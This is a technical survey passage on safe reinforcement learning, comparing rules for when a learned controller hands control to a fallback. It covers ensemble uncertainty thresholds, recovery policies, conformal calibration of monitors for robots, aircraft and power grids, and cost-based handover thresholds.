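An ensemble of ten quantile networks allows a second, epistemic threshold, $\sigma_e$, on how much the networks disagree about the average return. With $\sigma_a = 1.5$ alone, the ensemble collided in 0.3% of crossings, and crossings took 47.2 seconds. Adding $\sigma_e = 1$ reduced collisions to 0.0% and lengthened crossings to 48.9 seconds. Tightening $\sigma_a$ to 1 instead also reduced collisions to 0.0%, but lengthened crossings to 71.1 seconds. The researchers suggest that even in ordinary traffic, some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks still disagree about them.

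In training, no car drove faster than 15 metres per second. To test the epistemic threshold on unfamiliar traffic, Hoel and colleagues raised the maximum speed in stages to 25 metres per second and started the truck close to the junction, where nothing blocks its view. Without the threshold, collisions rose sharply as the cars became faster. A strict threshold kept collisions close to zero, but more trucks were still waiting when time ran out.

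This worked only if the ensemble was large enough and its networks disagreed enough about unfamiliar inputs. Each network includes a random component that training does not change, which encourages disagreement. The number of networks and the strength of this component made little difference in ordinary traffic, so a designer who tested only there would not notice if poor settings left the trigger unable to detect speeding cars.

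### A learned recovery policy

In *Recovery RL*, the learned recovery policy takes over when the discounted violation probability for the proposed action exceeds $\varepsilon$. After each step, training moves the safety critic's estimate of this probability towards

$$c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,E\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right],$$

which is 1 at a violation and the discounted estimate for the next step everywhere else. The researchers tried two versions of the recovery policy. One learns directly which actions the critic rates as safest, while the other uses a learned model of the environment to plan several steps ahead.

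Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded examples of violations. In one task, a robot arm must lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, and the recording contains 20,000 steps, 363 of which reach a violation. The system still performed well on this task with 1,000 recorded steps, but much worse with none.

Handovers during training create a problem for the task policy. Suppose it proposes moving right into a wall and the recovery policy moves left instead. If the task policy is trained on the action "left", it never learns what happens when it proposes "right" and may keep proposing it. The researchers therefore record the proposed action, "right", together with the actual result of moving left. Without this relabelling, the system rarely completed the task. However, the relabelling also teaches the task policy that driving at walls is harmless,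 so switching off the handover rule after training could be dangerous.

The six simulated tasks were two navigation tasks among obstacles, a maze, a maze seen only through images, and the block task with and without a moving obstacle. The researchers also tested a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. They compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations throughout training, after adding 1 to both counts. By this measure, their method was 2 to 20 times better than the next best in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. Four of the five earlier safety methods used the same type of critic and recorded data, so the advantage came mainly from how their method used the critic.

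The ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. A system with 99 successes scores 100 if it has no violations and 20 if it has four. The ratio also does not measure how often the recovery policy was in control.

### What the threshold in Recovery RL means

On the block task, the planning version kept violations fairly low over a range of values of $\varepsilon$ without losing much performance. Methods that subtract a penalty for violations from the reward were more sensitive to the size of the penalty.

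The best values of $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.35 across the tasks. Because the critics discount heavily, by factors between 0.5 and 0.85 per step, $\varepsilon$ mainly sets how early the warning comes, and a value of 0.35 does not mean accepting a 35% probability of a violation during the whole task. In the maze, where the discount is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.15, a collision that is certain to happen triggers a handover only two steps beforehand. The same calculation gives between three and eight steps for the other tasks.

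### Violations after recovery has begun

The supplement to *Recovery RL* reports how many violations occurred while the recovery policy was already in control:

| Task | Directly learned recovery | Recovery by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Blocks | 95% | 98% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks with moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

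The two navigation tasks had too few violations for a useful percentage.

In the maze and the basic block task, the critic nearly always raised the alarm before a violation, but the recovery policy did not prevent it. On the surgical robot, the critic had not raised the alarm when the violations occurred, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. The moving obstacle caused both kinds of failure.

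The table counts a failure against the recovery policy even when the alarm came too late for any action to prevent the violation. In the maze, where the rule triggers only two steps before a collision that is certain to happen, late alarms may explain many of the failures. A lower $\varepsilon$ or a higher discount factor would trigger the alarm earlier, whereas a recovery policy that fails despite enough warning needs more training or a different design. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could restart the simulation from the moment of handover and check whether any available action sequence avoids the violation.

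The researchers suggest asking a person to take over where a recovery policy is hard to learn. This would require an earlier alarm unless the person could act within the same few steps.

The planning version did much better than the directly learned one on both block tasks. The researchers suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. The two versions also used different thresholds or discounts, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of planning. On the basic block task, a violation that was certain to happen triggered the planning version six steps ahead and the directly learned one four steps ahead.

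### Handing over unless the critic sees progress

A more recent design gives control to the fallback by default. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, describe CALF-Wrapper, which combines a trained task policy with a hand-built controller that is known to reach a goal and stay there. The trigger is a lack of improvement in the critic's estimate of the average return. The wrapper stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, which starts as the estimate for the first state, and the task policy acts only if

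$$\hat v(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu.$$

If the condition holds, the new estimate becomes the reference. Otherwise the fallback acts, unless the wrapper randomly chooses the task policy, which it does with a probability that shrinks over time. The fallback always acts in the goal region.

The proof that the system eventually reaches the goal does not require the critic to be accurate. The designers cap the critic's estimates, so the reference can rise by $\nu$ only a limited number of times. The random choices also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After that, the fallback stays in control and brings the system to the goal as reliably as it would alone. But it can take a very long time for the fallback to gain permanent control. In the pendulum task, estimates cannot exceed 0 and $\nu$ is 0.0155. If the first estimate were −300, the task policy could act about 19,000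 times under this rule, while an episode lasts only 200 steps.

The guarantee covers only arrival at the goal, and the wrapper does not try to prevent violations on the way. The experiments are still useful because they vary how much control the task policy gets. Malaniya and colleagues tested six settings on four simulated tasks, with 100 episodes for each combination. The fallback always acts in the goal region. The target share in the table is the minimum share of steps that the random choices would give the task policy without that rule. The robot in the right-hand columns can collect a moving treasure before going to its goal.

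| Target share for task policy | Pendulum: fallback steps | Return | Ends at goal | Robot: fallback steps | Return | Ends at goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 100% | −373 | 100% | 100% | −30.1 | 100% |
| 0% | 88% | −215 | 100% | 70% | 23.4 | 100% |
| 10% | 85% | −203 | 100% | 56% | 33.3 | 100% |
| 35% | 77% | −215 | 100% | 48% | 34.3 | 100% |
| 50% | 74% | −220 | 100% | 44% | 34.3 | 98% |
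| 70% | 67% | −274 | 92% | 28% | 34.0 | 6% |

The pendulum's task policy alone had a return of −341 and ended at the goal in 77% of episodes, so the combination was better than either policy on its own. For the robot, raising the target share from 50% to 70% hardly changed the average return, but the robot then almost never finished at its goal because the fallback regained control too late to bring it there.

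These results are for well-trained task policies, where the combined policy had a significantly higher return than the fallback alone in 23 of 24 combinations of task and setting. With poorly trained policies, its return was significantly higher in one combination and significantly lower in 15. In one task, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. With a poorly trained task policy and a target share of 10%, the vehicle still ended at the goal every time, but its return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

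Malaniya and colleagues also varied $\nu$ from a sixteenth of their recommended value to 1,024 times it, using well-trained task policies and no random choices. Every episode ended at the goal. For the underwater vehicle and the treasure robot, the return stayed close to its best over a wide range and was clearly worse at about 16 times the recommended value. For the pendulum, the return began to fall only at about 256 times the recommended value. In the fourth task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the return fell irregularly as $\nu$ increased.

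The wrapper also tolerated errors in the critic. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 200 times $\nu$ to every estimate, and the system still always ended at the goal. At the highest noise level, the underwater vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly the fallback's return on its own. This is probably because one large overestimate raises the reference so far that later estimates cannot exceed it. Noise therefore tends to give control to the fallback, whereas it can also cause missed handovers under a rule with a fixed risk limit.

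### Comparing the returns of two policies

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that switches between two learned driving policies. In the first stage of training, a person supervises the car and takes over when necessary, and the system learns a human-guided policy from these interventions. In the second stage, a copy of this policy continues to learn from rewards alone. The copy serves as the task policy and the human-guided policy as the fallback, so no person takes control in this stage.

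A distributional critic predicts a mean return $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the action that each policy proposes. Treating both returns as independent Gaussian quantities, the system calculates the probability that the task policy's return is higher:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{Q_{\text{task}} - Q_{\text{fallback}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{fallback}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fallback acts if $P$ is at most $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.15$, the task policy needs a probability above 85%. Suppose its mean return is 10 points higher and both standard deviations are 5. Then $P$ is 92% and the task policy acts. If its own standard deviation were 20, $P$ would be 69% and the fallback would act.

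The rule therefore requires a larger advantage when returns are more variable. But like a variance threshold, it cannot distinguish a rare crash from harmless delays that make returns equally variable.

In a driving simulator, the human-guided policy alone reached its destination in 83% of test episodes, with 0.31 crashes per episode. After the second stage, the system reached it in 91%, with 0.16 crashes per episode. The system crashed 176 times during training, while each method that learned without human help crashed more than 7,000 times. The additional reward-based training contributed to these results, so they do not isolate the effect of the switch.

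Li and colleagues tested the threshold more directly by setting $\delta$ to 0.5, which picks the policy with the higher mean return. Performance dropped by 50% in the second stage of training, compared with 20% at $\delta = 0.15$ and 70% without any switching. Two values of $\delta$ are too few to show how performance varies with the threshold, and the experiment measured the performance loss during training rather than the risk in use. They also trained and tested a vehicle on campus roads. It completed its training route and handled pedestrians, obstacles and a busy intersection on the two routes, but they give no failure rate.

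### A tail estimate that switches the training objective

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, use a trigger that does focus on the tail, but it changes how the policy learns and not who is in control. After a batch of episodes, the method compares their total costs with a reference distribution that the designers consider acceptable. From this comparison it calculates an upper bound on the policy's risk:

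$$\text{risk} \le \text{risk under the reference} + B \times \text{discrepancy}.$$

The discrepancy measures how far the observed costs are from the reference, and $B$ is a constant that depends on the risk measure and the reference. If the reference has a risk of 1%, $B$ is 2 and the discrepancy is 0.02, the bound is 5%. Training increases reward while the bound is within the permitted risk, and otherwise only reduces cost until the bound falls back within it.

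The comparison uses all the observed costs, not only the few in the tail. Chemingui and colleagues report significantly fewer and less severe violations during training on simulated control tasks. However, the method counts every cost above the limit as equal to the limit. Because it ignores how far an episode exceeds the limit, the bound is closer to a chance constraint than to CVaR.

The method also cannot intervene during an episode. If a car suddenly appears in front of the truck, the current policy remains in control, and only later training can change how it reacts.

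### The missing experiment with CVaR

None of these systems hands over control when CVaR crosses a threshold. SteinGate does not hand over control, and the others use variance, a discounted violation probability, improvement in average return, or a comparison of two returns. The cart-pole rule described at the start comes closest, but it averages the worst 10% of predicted recovery times rather than costs. The CVaR results of Hoel and colleagues concern training, so they do not show how a CVaR threshold would perform.

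The same junction would be a good place to test this. The quantile network can already estimate any part of the return distribution, so researchers could rerun the 1,000 crossings with a CVaR threshold in place of the variance threshold and plot collisions against crossing time for both. A separate critic for collision costs would be better still, for the reasons given earlier.

### What the threshold sweeps share

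In both systems with detailed results, a moderate amount of handover brought most of the benefit. The truck avoided more than two thirds of its collisions while taking less than two extra seconds, and the pendulum did best with a setting between its two extremes. The effect of further handovers depends on the fallback. Stricter thresholds delay the truck more and more because its stop action never completes the crossing. The pendulum's fallback can finish the task alone, so too many handovers only make the system less efficient.

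The thresholds do not transfer between tasks. A $\sigma_a$ of 2 would mean something else if the penalty for a collision were 100 points instead of 10. *Recovery RL* tuned $\varepsilon$ for each task, using the same ratio it used to compare methods. It tuned the competing methods on that ratio too, which makes the comparison fairer. But on a new task, it might not be possible to find a good threshold by trial and error.

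A more basic limit is that measuring rare collisions takes many simulated crossings. If the truck with the strictest threshold had no collisions in 5,000 crossings, its true collision rate could still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes independent crossings, but these repeat the same 1,000 traffic situations. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 different crossings without a collision. At 61 seconds each, that is about 500 hours of driving, which is easy to run in a simulator but slow on a road.

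More simulated crossings would make the estimate more precise only for the simulator's own traffic. At the simulated junction, the truck has the exact position and speed of every visible car, and the fallback takes control as soon as the rule triggers. The measured tail therefore excludes the effects of faulty sensors and delayed handovers unless the designers simulate them.

The component that fails in simulation may not be the one that fails on a real robot. In most of the simulated tasks with enough violations to compare, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation occurred, but on the surgical robot it never was. The researchers ran each method only three times on the robot, which also differed from most of the simulated tasks in its reliance on camera images, among other things. Even so, someone who had studied only the simulated failures would probably have tried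 to improve the recovery policy, when the robot needed a better critic.

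## Calibration studies that set the threshold for a chosen error rate

*Recovery RL* tuned ε separately for each task, and a critic's scores may be in units that designers can't interpret. Calibration avoids both problems by fitting the threshold to recorded runs. The designers choose an error rate, such as a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs, and use the records to find a threshold that stays within it, even if the risk score is badly wrong. They have to choose the rate on other grounds, such as the consequences of false alarms and missed failures or the number of alarms a supervisor can handle.

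### Ranks instead of units

Suppose the designers have 50 recorded runs in which the task policy succeeded without help. They note the highest risk score in each run. A rule would have interrupted a run exactly when this score exceeded the rule's threshold.

If a 51st successful run takes place under the same conditions, nothing distinguishes it from the other 50, so its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. The chance that it is one of the five highest is 5/51, or 9.8%. That is also the chance that the new run triggers a false alarm if the designers set the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 50 recorded maximums.

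In general, let $M_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest of $n$ recorded maxima and $\delta$ the permitted false-alarm rate. The designers choose

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad P(M_{\text{new}} > M_{(k)}) \le 1-\frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

With 50 runs and a $\delta$ of 10%, $k$ is 46, which again gives the fifth-highest maximum. This method is called split conformal calibration, where "split" means that the designers keep the calibration runs separate from the critic's training data. They do this because a critic may give unusually low scores to successful runs it has already seen.

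The derivation assumes that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, and nothing about the critic. If all the critic's estimates doubled, the threshold would double too, and the rule would interrupt the same runs. Errors in the size of the estimates, which make a fixed cost limit unreliable, are harmless here as long as the critic ranks the runs correctly.

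After calibration, a CVaR threshold limits how often the rule makes a mistake, but no longer limits the average loss in the worst outcomes. A missed accident counts as one mistake whether the loss is 10 or 1,000. The designers could calibrate on severe accidents alone, but they would then have fewer records.

The designers need the maximum over the run because a low false-alarm rate at each step can become a high one over the whole run.

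### Successful runs and failed runs

Calibrating on failures limits misses in the same way. For each of 50 recorded failures, the designers note the risk score at the last moment when the fallback could still have helped. They set the threshold at the lowest of these scores and hand over control whenever a score reaches it. The system then misses a new failure only if its score is the lowest of the 51, which has a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. With 50 failures, the only way to guarantee a lower miss rate is to hand over every time. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% takes 99 failures, and 0.1% takes 999.

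The simulated truck collided in 1.7% of crossings without a handover rule, so collecting 99 collisions would take about 5,800 crossings. A vehicle that fails once in 100,000 trips would need almost ten million trips to produce 99 failures, and outside a simulator each failure would do real damage. But a modest guarantee can still be valuable when failures are rare, because the miss rate applies only to runs that would have failed. With a 2% miss rate, only 0.03% of the truck's crossings would end in a collision without a warning.

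These error rates differ from the rates of false and missed handovers defined earlier, because recorded runs show outcomes rather than true risks. Calibration on successful runs counts a justified handover as a false alarm whenever the run would have ended well by luck.

There may be no threshold that satisfies both limits. If the limit on failures requires a threshold of at most 12 and the limit on successful runs requires at least 20, the designers have to give up one of the guarantees or find a better score.

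### False alarms in robot runs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on successful runs only, because deliberately causing failures could endanger the robot and its surroundings. Its system, FIPER, monitors robots trained by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the calibration works the same way for both.

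FIPER combines two triggers, neither of which is a tail measure. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, using a network trained on images from successful runs to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network. Its copying error tends to be larger on unfamiliar images. The second trigger samples many next movements from the policy and measures their entropy, which is high when the policy has no clear plan. Römer and colleagues prefer entropy to variance because a policy with a clear plan may still propose two very different movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

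FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. If each threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most $\delta$, the combined rule does too. If FIPER instead raised an alarm when either sum exceeded its threshold, the rate could be as high as $2\delta$.

The researchers tested three simulated tasks, with 50 calibration runs each, and two tasks on real robots, with ten each. The real robots had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape and push a chair under a table. Ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or 9.1%, so on the real robots the researchers could guarantee only the highest of their ten target rates, which ranged from 1% to 10%.

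| Threshold | Has a guarantee | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's maximum | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% of the time limit |
| Band that varies over the run | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate threshold at each step | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The results are averages over the five tasks and the ten target rates, whose mean is 5.5%. Even the thresholds with a guarantee therefore produced two to three times as many false alarms as intended. Römer and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration, whereas most of their test runs included changes such as blocks of a different size. They also used the same successful runs to train the image score and to set the thresholds, although split conformal calibration requires separate runs for each.

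Their main results use the separate threshold at each step, which lets false alarms accumulate over the run. They prefer it because it warns earlier, and they consider the guaranteed thresholds better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them. This may be sensible for a robot that could injure someone, but the proved limit on false alarms does not apply to the main results.

A later comparison also found that FIPER could be accurate but slow to warn. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested it on the robot policy OpenVLA at target rates from 5% to 25%. FIPER's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone, was 81%, compared with 77% for their own monitor. But its first warning came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for theirs, counting missed failures as 100%. Their monitor scores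 both the current image and the predicted result of the next movements, and warns if either score is too high. They calibrate the two scores separately, so the limit on false alarms for the whole monitor is up to twice the chosen rate.

### Missed warnings in flight tests

In a flight test, a pilot flies manoeuvres that reveal how a new aircraft behaves, and must abort before the aircraft exceeds its limits. Feldman, Harp and colleagues built a monitor for this decision and calibrated it on failures (*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, 2025). They simulated an aircraft with randomly chosen flight characteristics while the pilot pushed the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A run failed if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The monitor had to give a warning at least 0.25 seconds before that, which would leave a human pilot very little time to react.

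At each moment, a linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three measurements. The monitor computes a score, which is the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest example from a failed run minus the squared distance to the nearest example from a safe run. A low score means danger. To calibrate the threshold, Feldman and colleagues calculated the same score for each of 50 failures, using the other 49 as the failed examples. This variant, known as full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration set, which helps when failures are scarce.

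The researchers repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 failures and tested the monitors on 500 runs. The measured miss rate was always below the chosen one. The monitors also raised no alarm on most safe runs across the range of chosen rates.

Scores without the prediction step also kept to the chosen miss rate but raised more alarms in safe runs, so meeting that rate does not show that a score is good. The best score was the predicted sideways acceleration, although its average miss rate slightly exceeded the limit, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to the small number of repetitions. Their more complicated score is meant for cases where the safety limit is not a single measurable quantity.

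The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is a random draw from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If the aircraft has a fault that the simulator never produces, the guaranteed miss rate does not apply.

### Handing a power grid to an optimiser

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses a calibrated threshold to trigger the handover from a reinforcement learner to a fallback. The learner operates a simulated local electricity network by setting generators, batteries and transformers. The fallback is an optimiser that finds the cheapest settings for the current period that satisfy a simplified model of the network's limits.

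Epistemic uncertainty triggers the handover. Each critic in an ensemble predicts a return distribution for the proposed action, and the score is the average squared distance between these distributions and the one obtained by averaging their quantiles. The score can therefore reflect disagreement about the tail even when the critics agree on the average return. Zhang also estimates aleatoric uncertainty, but the handover rule doesn't use it, so a familiar danger like the hidden car at the junction would not trigger a handover.

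Zhang set the threshold using simulated states in which the learner did much worse than a reference policy, such as during surges in demand or sudden losses of solar power. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of these critical states score below the threshold, so $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated share of misses. It is not a limit on the violation probability.

| Tolerated misses | Episodes with a handover | Excess constraint cost removed |
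|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The excess constraint cost is how much the learner's cost for overloads and voltage violations exceeds that of the reference policy in critical states. Picking 75.8% of episodes at random would have removed at most about 76% of this excess on average. The uncertainty score is clearly better than chance, but the rule leaves the learner in sole control of only a quarter of the episodes. Allowing 20% misses instead of 10% gives the learner another 14% of episodes but lowers the cost reduction by six percentage points.

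Zhang used an ordinary quantile without the rank correction and did not prove a limit on misses. The test episodes also included kinds of disturbance not in the calibration set, such as weather records from another source, so a proof that assumes exchangeable runs would not have covered them.

Zhang's experiments also show why recognising unfamiliar situations is not enough. Standard novelty scores separated familiar from unfamiliar episodes almost as well as the ensemble did, but their rank correlation with the learner's loss of reward was around −0.2, compared with 0.61 for the ensemble's score. For excess constraint cost, the correlation was at most 0.11, compared with 0.46. Handing over control based on a calibrated novelty score could therefore interrupt many episodes that the learner would have managed well.

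### Checking at every step without calibration runs

The methods so far need recorded runs that resemble future ones. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead have the monitor test a barrier certificate during the run. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of $B$ at the start. But $B$ may be a neural network trained on data, and the last condition can then fail without anyone noticing.

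The monitor bets against that condition. It starts with a wealth of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it after every step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\left(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(s_{t+1}) - B(s_t)]\right).$$

The monitor sets the stake $\lambda_t$ before the step and raises it when $B$ has recently risen. If $\lambda_t$ is 5 and $B$ rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the wealth grows by 10%. The stake is at most $1/B(s_t)$, so the wealth cannot become negative.

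If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average. A monitor that stops as soon as its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore has an average final wealth of at most 1, so it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ (here the false-alarm rate, not the tail level). This result is Ville's inequality. For example, an alarm set at a wealth of 10 has a false-alarm rate of at most 10% over the whole run, however often the monitor checks. The bound applies to each run separately, so keeping the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs to at most 10% would require a threshold of 1,000 in each run.

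Cao and colleagues tested two valid certificates with a limit of 5%, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. No starting state had an alarm rate above 0.9%. With two invalid certificates, about 80% of starting states had an alarm rate above 5%.

An alarm means that the certificate has become doubtful, not necessarily that the system is in danger. In one test, a disturbance made a certificate invalid and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region. The monitor can also miss real danger. If $B$ starts at 0.2 and rises steadily to 1, the limit on the stakes keeps the wealth at or below 5, which is too low to raise an alarm at a 10% false-alarm rate. This is consistent with the certificate, which allowed a 20% chance of leaving the safe region.

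The researchers also tested a robot arm with injected faults, such as motion commands rotated by 180 degrees. An alarm triggered a protective stop that locked the joints. They compared a constant alarm level of 10 with one that rose to 10 by the end of the run and one that fell to 10.

| Alarm level | Proved limit on false alarms | Faulty runs that left the permitted space |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 46.1% |
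| Starts at 3.7 | 27% | 10.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Starts at 546 | 10% | 36.1% |

The best result comes from the setting that drops the 10% limit. Stopping the faulty robot prevented few task completions, mainly because it completed only 6.7% of tasks without the stop. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the permitted space within 35 to 39 steps, too soon for the monitor to gather enough evidence. A rule that reacts to a single high risk score could in principle respond faster than this monitor, which has to wait for a pattern.

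### What an average error rate can hide

A conformal guarantee holds on average across situations, so a rule can satisfy it and still be unreliable in one of them. If a fifth of all collisions at the junction involve a car from the west, a rule that misses half of those and none of the others has a miss rate of 10%, which meets a 10% limit. The designers could calibrate each direction separately, but each threshold would then be based on fewer failures.

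The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Designers with an unlucky set get a worse threshold and have no way of knowing it from the set alone. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give the distribution of the error rate for a fixed calibration set, which is a beta distribution. For a threshold at the lowest score among the recorded failures, it gives the following miss rates:

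| Recorded failures | Average miss rate | Exceeded by one calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The designers need about 150 records, not 50, to be 95% confident that their own threshold misses at most 2% of failures.

New runs must also resemble the old ones, and the FIPER results suggest how much the error rate can change when they do not. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared failure monitors on tasks that were in the training data and tasks that were not. One monitor, which measures the distance to the nearest successful examples, had a balanced accuracy of 76% on the familiar tasks and 64% on the new ones. Another distance-based monitor fell from 67% to 51%, barely better than chance. Such drops are a particular problem for handover rules because unfamiliar conditions are one of the main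 reasons for having a fallback.

A threshold can meet its promised miss rate and still be useless if it interrupts most successful runs. If a critic's scores carry no information about risk, as Prasad's audit found for many claims about risk differences, they have the same distribution in failed and successful runs. A threshold that misses only 2% of failures then hands over control in 98% of successful runs, and one that interrupts only 10% of successful runs catches only 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues got a result close to the first case when they let either of FIPER's scores raise an alarm and used a separate threshold at each step. The monitor caught practically every failure but interrupted 95% of successful runs. A promised miss rate should therefore always be reported with the measured deferral rate in successful runs.

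### Calibrating again under the combined policy

Turning on a handover rule changes the runs that follow. Suppose the designers calibrate on runs recorded with the rule off. Once the rule is on, the truck sometimes halts before the junction and later has to start from a standstill in dense traffic. If the recordings contain few such states, the new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones.

Tabbara and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated overtaking task on a two-way road. A simple controller drives ahead without avoiding other cars. Under the original rule, a learned safe policy takes over when a critic's estimate of the safety margin is zero or less. This margin is roughly the smallest distance to a collision or the road's edge that the safe policy would allow from the next state on.

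In the first phase, the researchers correct the critic's overestimates of the margin. They take one random state from each of 10,000 runs, let the safe policy drive from there, and record how much the critic overestimated the margin. The conformal quantile of these errors becomes a safety allowance, and the new rule hands over control when the estimate minus the allowance is zero or less. With an error rate of 6%, the corrected estimate should be too high in at most 6% of states. But the 10,000 runs used the original rule, which hands over later, so the new rule leads to different states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold after this change.

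Researchers trained five critics, each with its own safe policy, and tested each pair in 50 runs. The simple controller alone had a violation in 46% of runs. Four of the pairs reduced this to between 2% and 8%, but the fifth only to 22%. The fifth pair had the largest safety allowance and so handed over control earliest. The researchers suspect that its safe policy took over far from any danger, in states it had hardly seen in training. A more cautious threshold can therefore cause violations if the fallback has learned only to handle emergencies.

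Combining the five pairs guarded against the bad one. The ensemble hands over control only if all five corrected estimates predict danger, and then uses the safe policy with the highest estimate. It had violations in 4% of runs when it chose a safe policy again at every step, and in 6% when it kept the same one until the danger had passed. However, choosing the highest of five estimates brings back the selection effect described earlier. If each estimate is too optimistic in up to 6% of states, at least one of the five could be too optimistic in up to 30% of states.

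The second phase addresses the shift directly. Tabbara and colleagues fix the combined policy, including its thresholds, run it from new starting states like those expected in use, and count the runs with a violation. These runs include the effects of the handovers, so the result doesn't depend on whether the first calibration was valid. Two violations in 50 runs, as in the ensemble test, would put the true violation rate below about 12% with 95% confidence. With 40 violations in 1,000 runs, the upper limit would be just over 5%.

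This second calibration certifies the threshold but does not improve it. If the designers change the threshold because the result is too poor, they change the combined policy again and need new runs. They also need new runs if they test ten thresholds and keep the one with the fewest violations, since its low count may be due to chance.

The new runs also cannot replace the original recordings for estimating the two error rates. When the rule interrupts a run, nobody sees whether the task policy would have failed, so a handover that prevented a collision looks the same in the record as an unnecessary one.

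## Counterfactual experiments on whether a handover pays

In a simulator, researchers can restore the state at the moment of a handover and compare what happens with and without it. To judge which was better, they have to score how bad each outcome is, and those scores also determine where the threshold should be.

### A threshold from costs

Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the loss if the task policy continues from the current state, $L_{\text{fall}}$ the loss if the fallback takes over, and $h$ the cost of the handover itself, such as a delay. On average, a handover pays when

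$$E[L_{\text{task}}] > E[L_{\text{fall}}] + h.$$

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for a handover. If the fallback never collides, the truck should hand over when its collision probability exceeds 10/1,000, or 1%. If the fallback collides with probability 0.5%, the threshold rises to 1.5%. In the comparative rule described earlier, these penalties correspond to a tolerance η of 1%, although a guarantee for a long task needs a much smaller η. $L_{\text{task}}$ should also account for later handovers, as the critic for the combined policy does.

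The rule goes back to Chow's reject rule for classifiers. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving the optimal rule in 1957, both for a fixed penalty for abstaining and for a limit on how often the classifier may abstain. A robot's fallback is more complicated than abstaining with a fixed penalty, because it may succeed in one state and fail in another.

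Designers who cannot assign a cost to a handover can limit the deferral rate instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best rule is a threshold on expected loss whether designers set a fixed cost, a target risk or a minimum share of accepted cases. So if a 1% limit on deferrals results in a threshold of 40, the designers have implicitly set the cost of a handover at 40. This holds only if the risk estimates are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

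### Replacing the average with CVaR

A designer who cares mainly about the tail can replace both averages with CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_{\text{task}}) > \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_{\text{fall}}) + h.$$

The handover cost needs no adjustment for risk, because adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises CVaR by exactly that amount. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) includes this property, translation invariance, among its six axioms for risk measures in robotics.

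Using CVaR lowers the handover threshold considerably. If the only possible loss is 1,000 with probability $p$, its CVaR is $1{,}000 \times \min(p/\alpha, 1)$. With a tail level $\alpha$ of 5% and a risk-free fallback, the truck hands over when the collision probability exceeds 0.05% instead of 1%. It accepts a certain loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of just over 0.5. As *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) explains, CVaR can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $1/\alpha$, which is 20 here.

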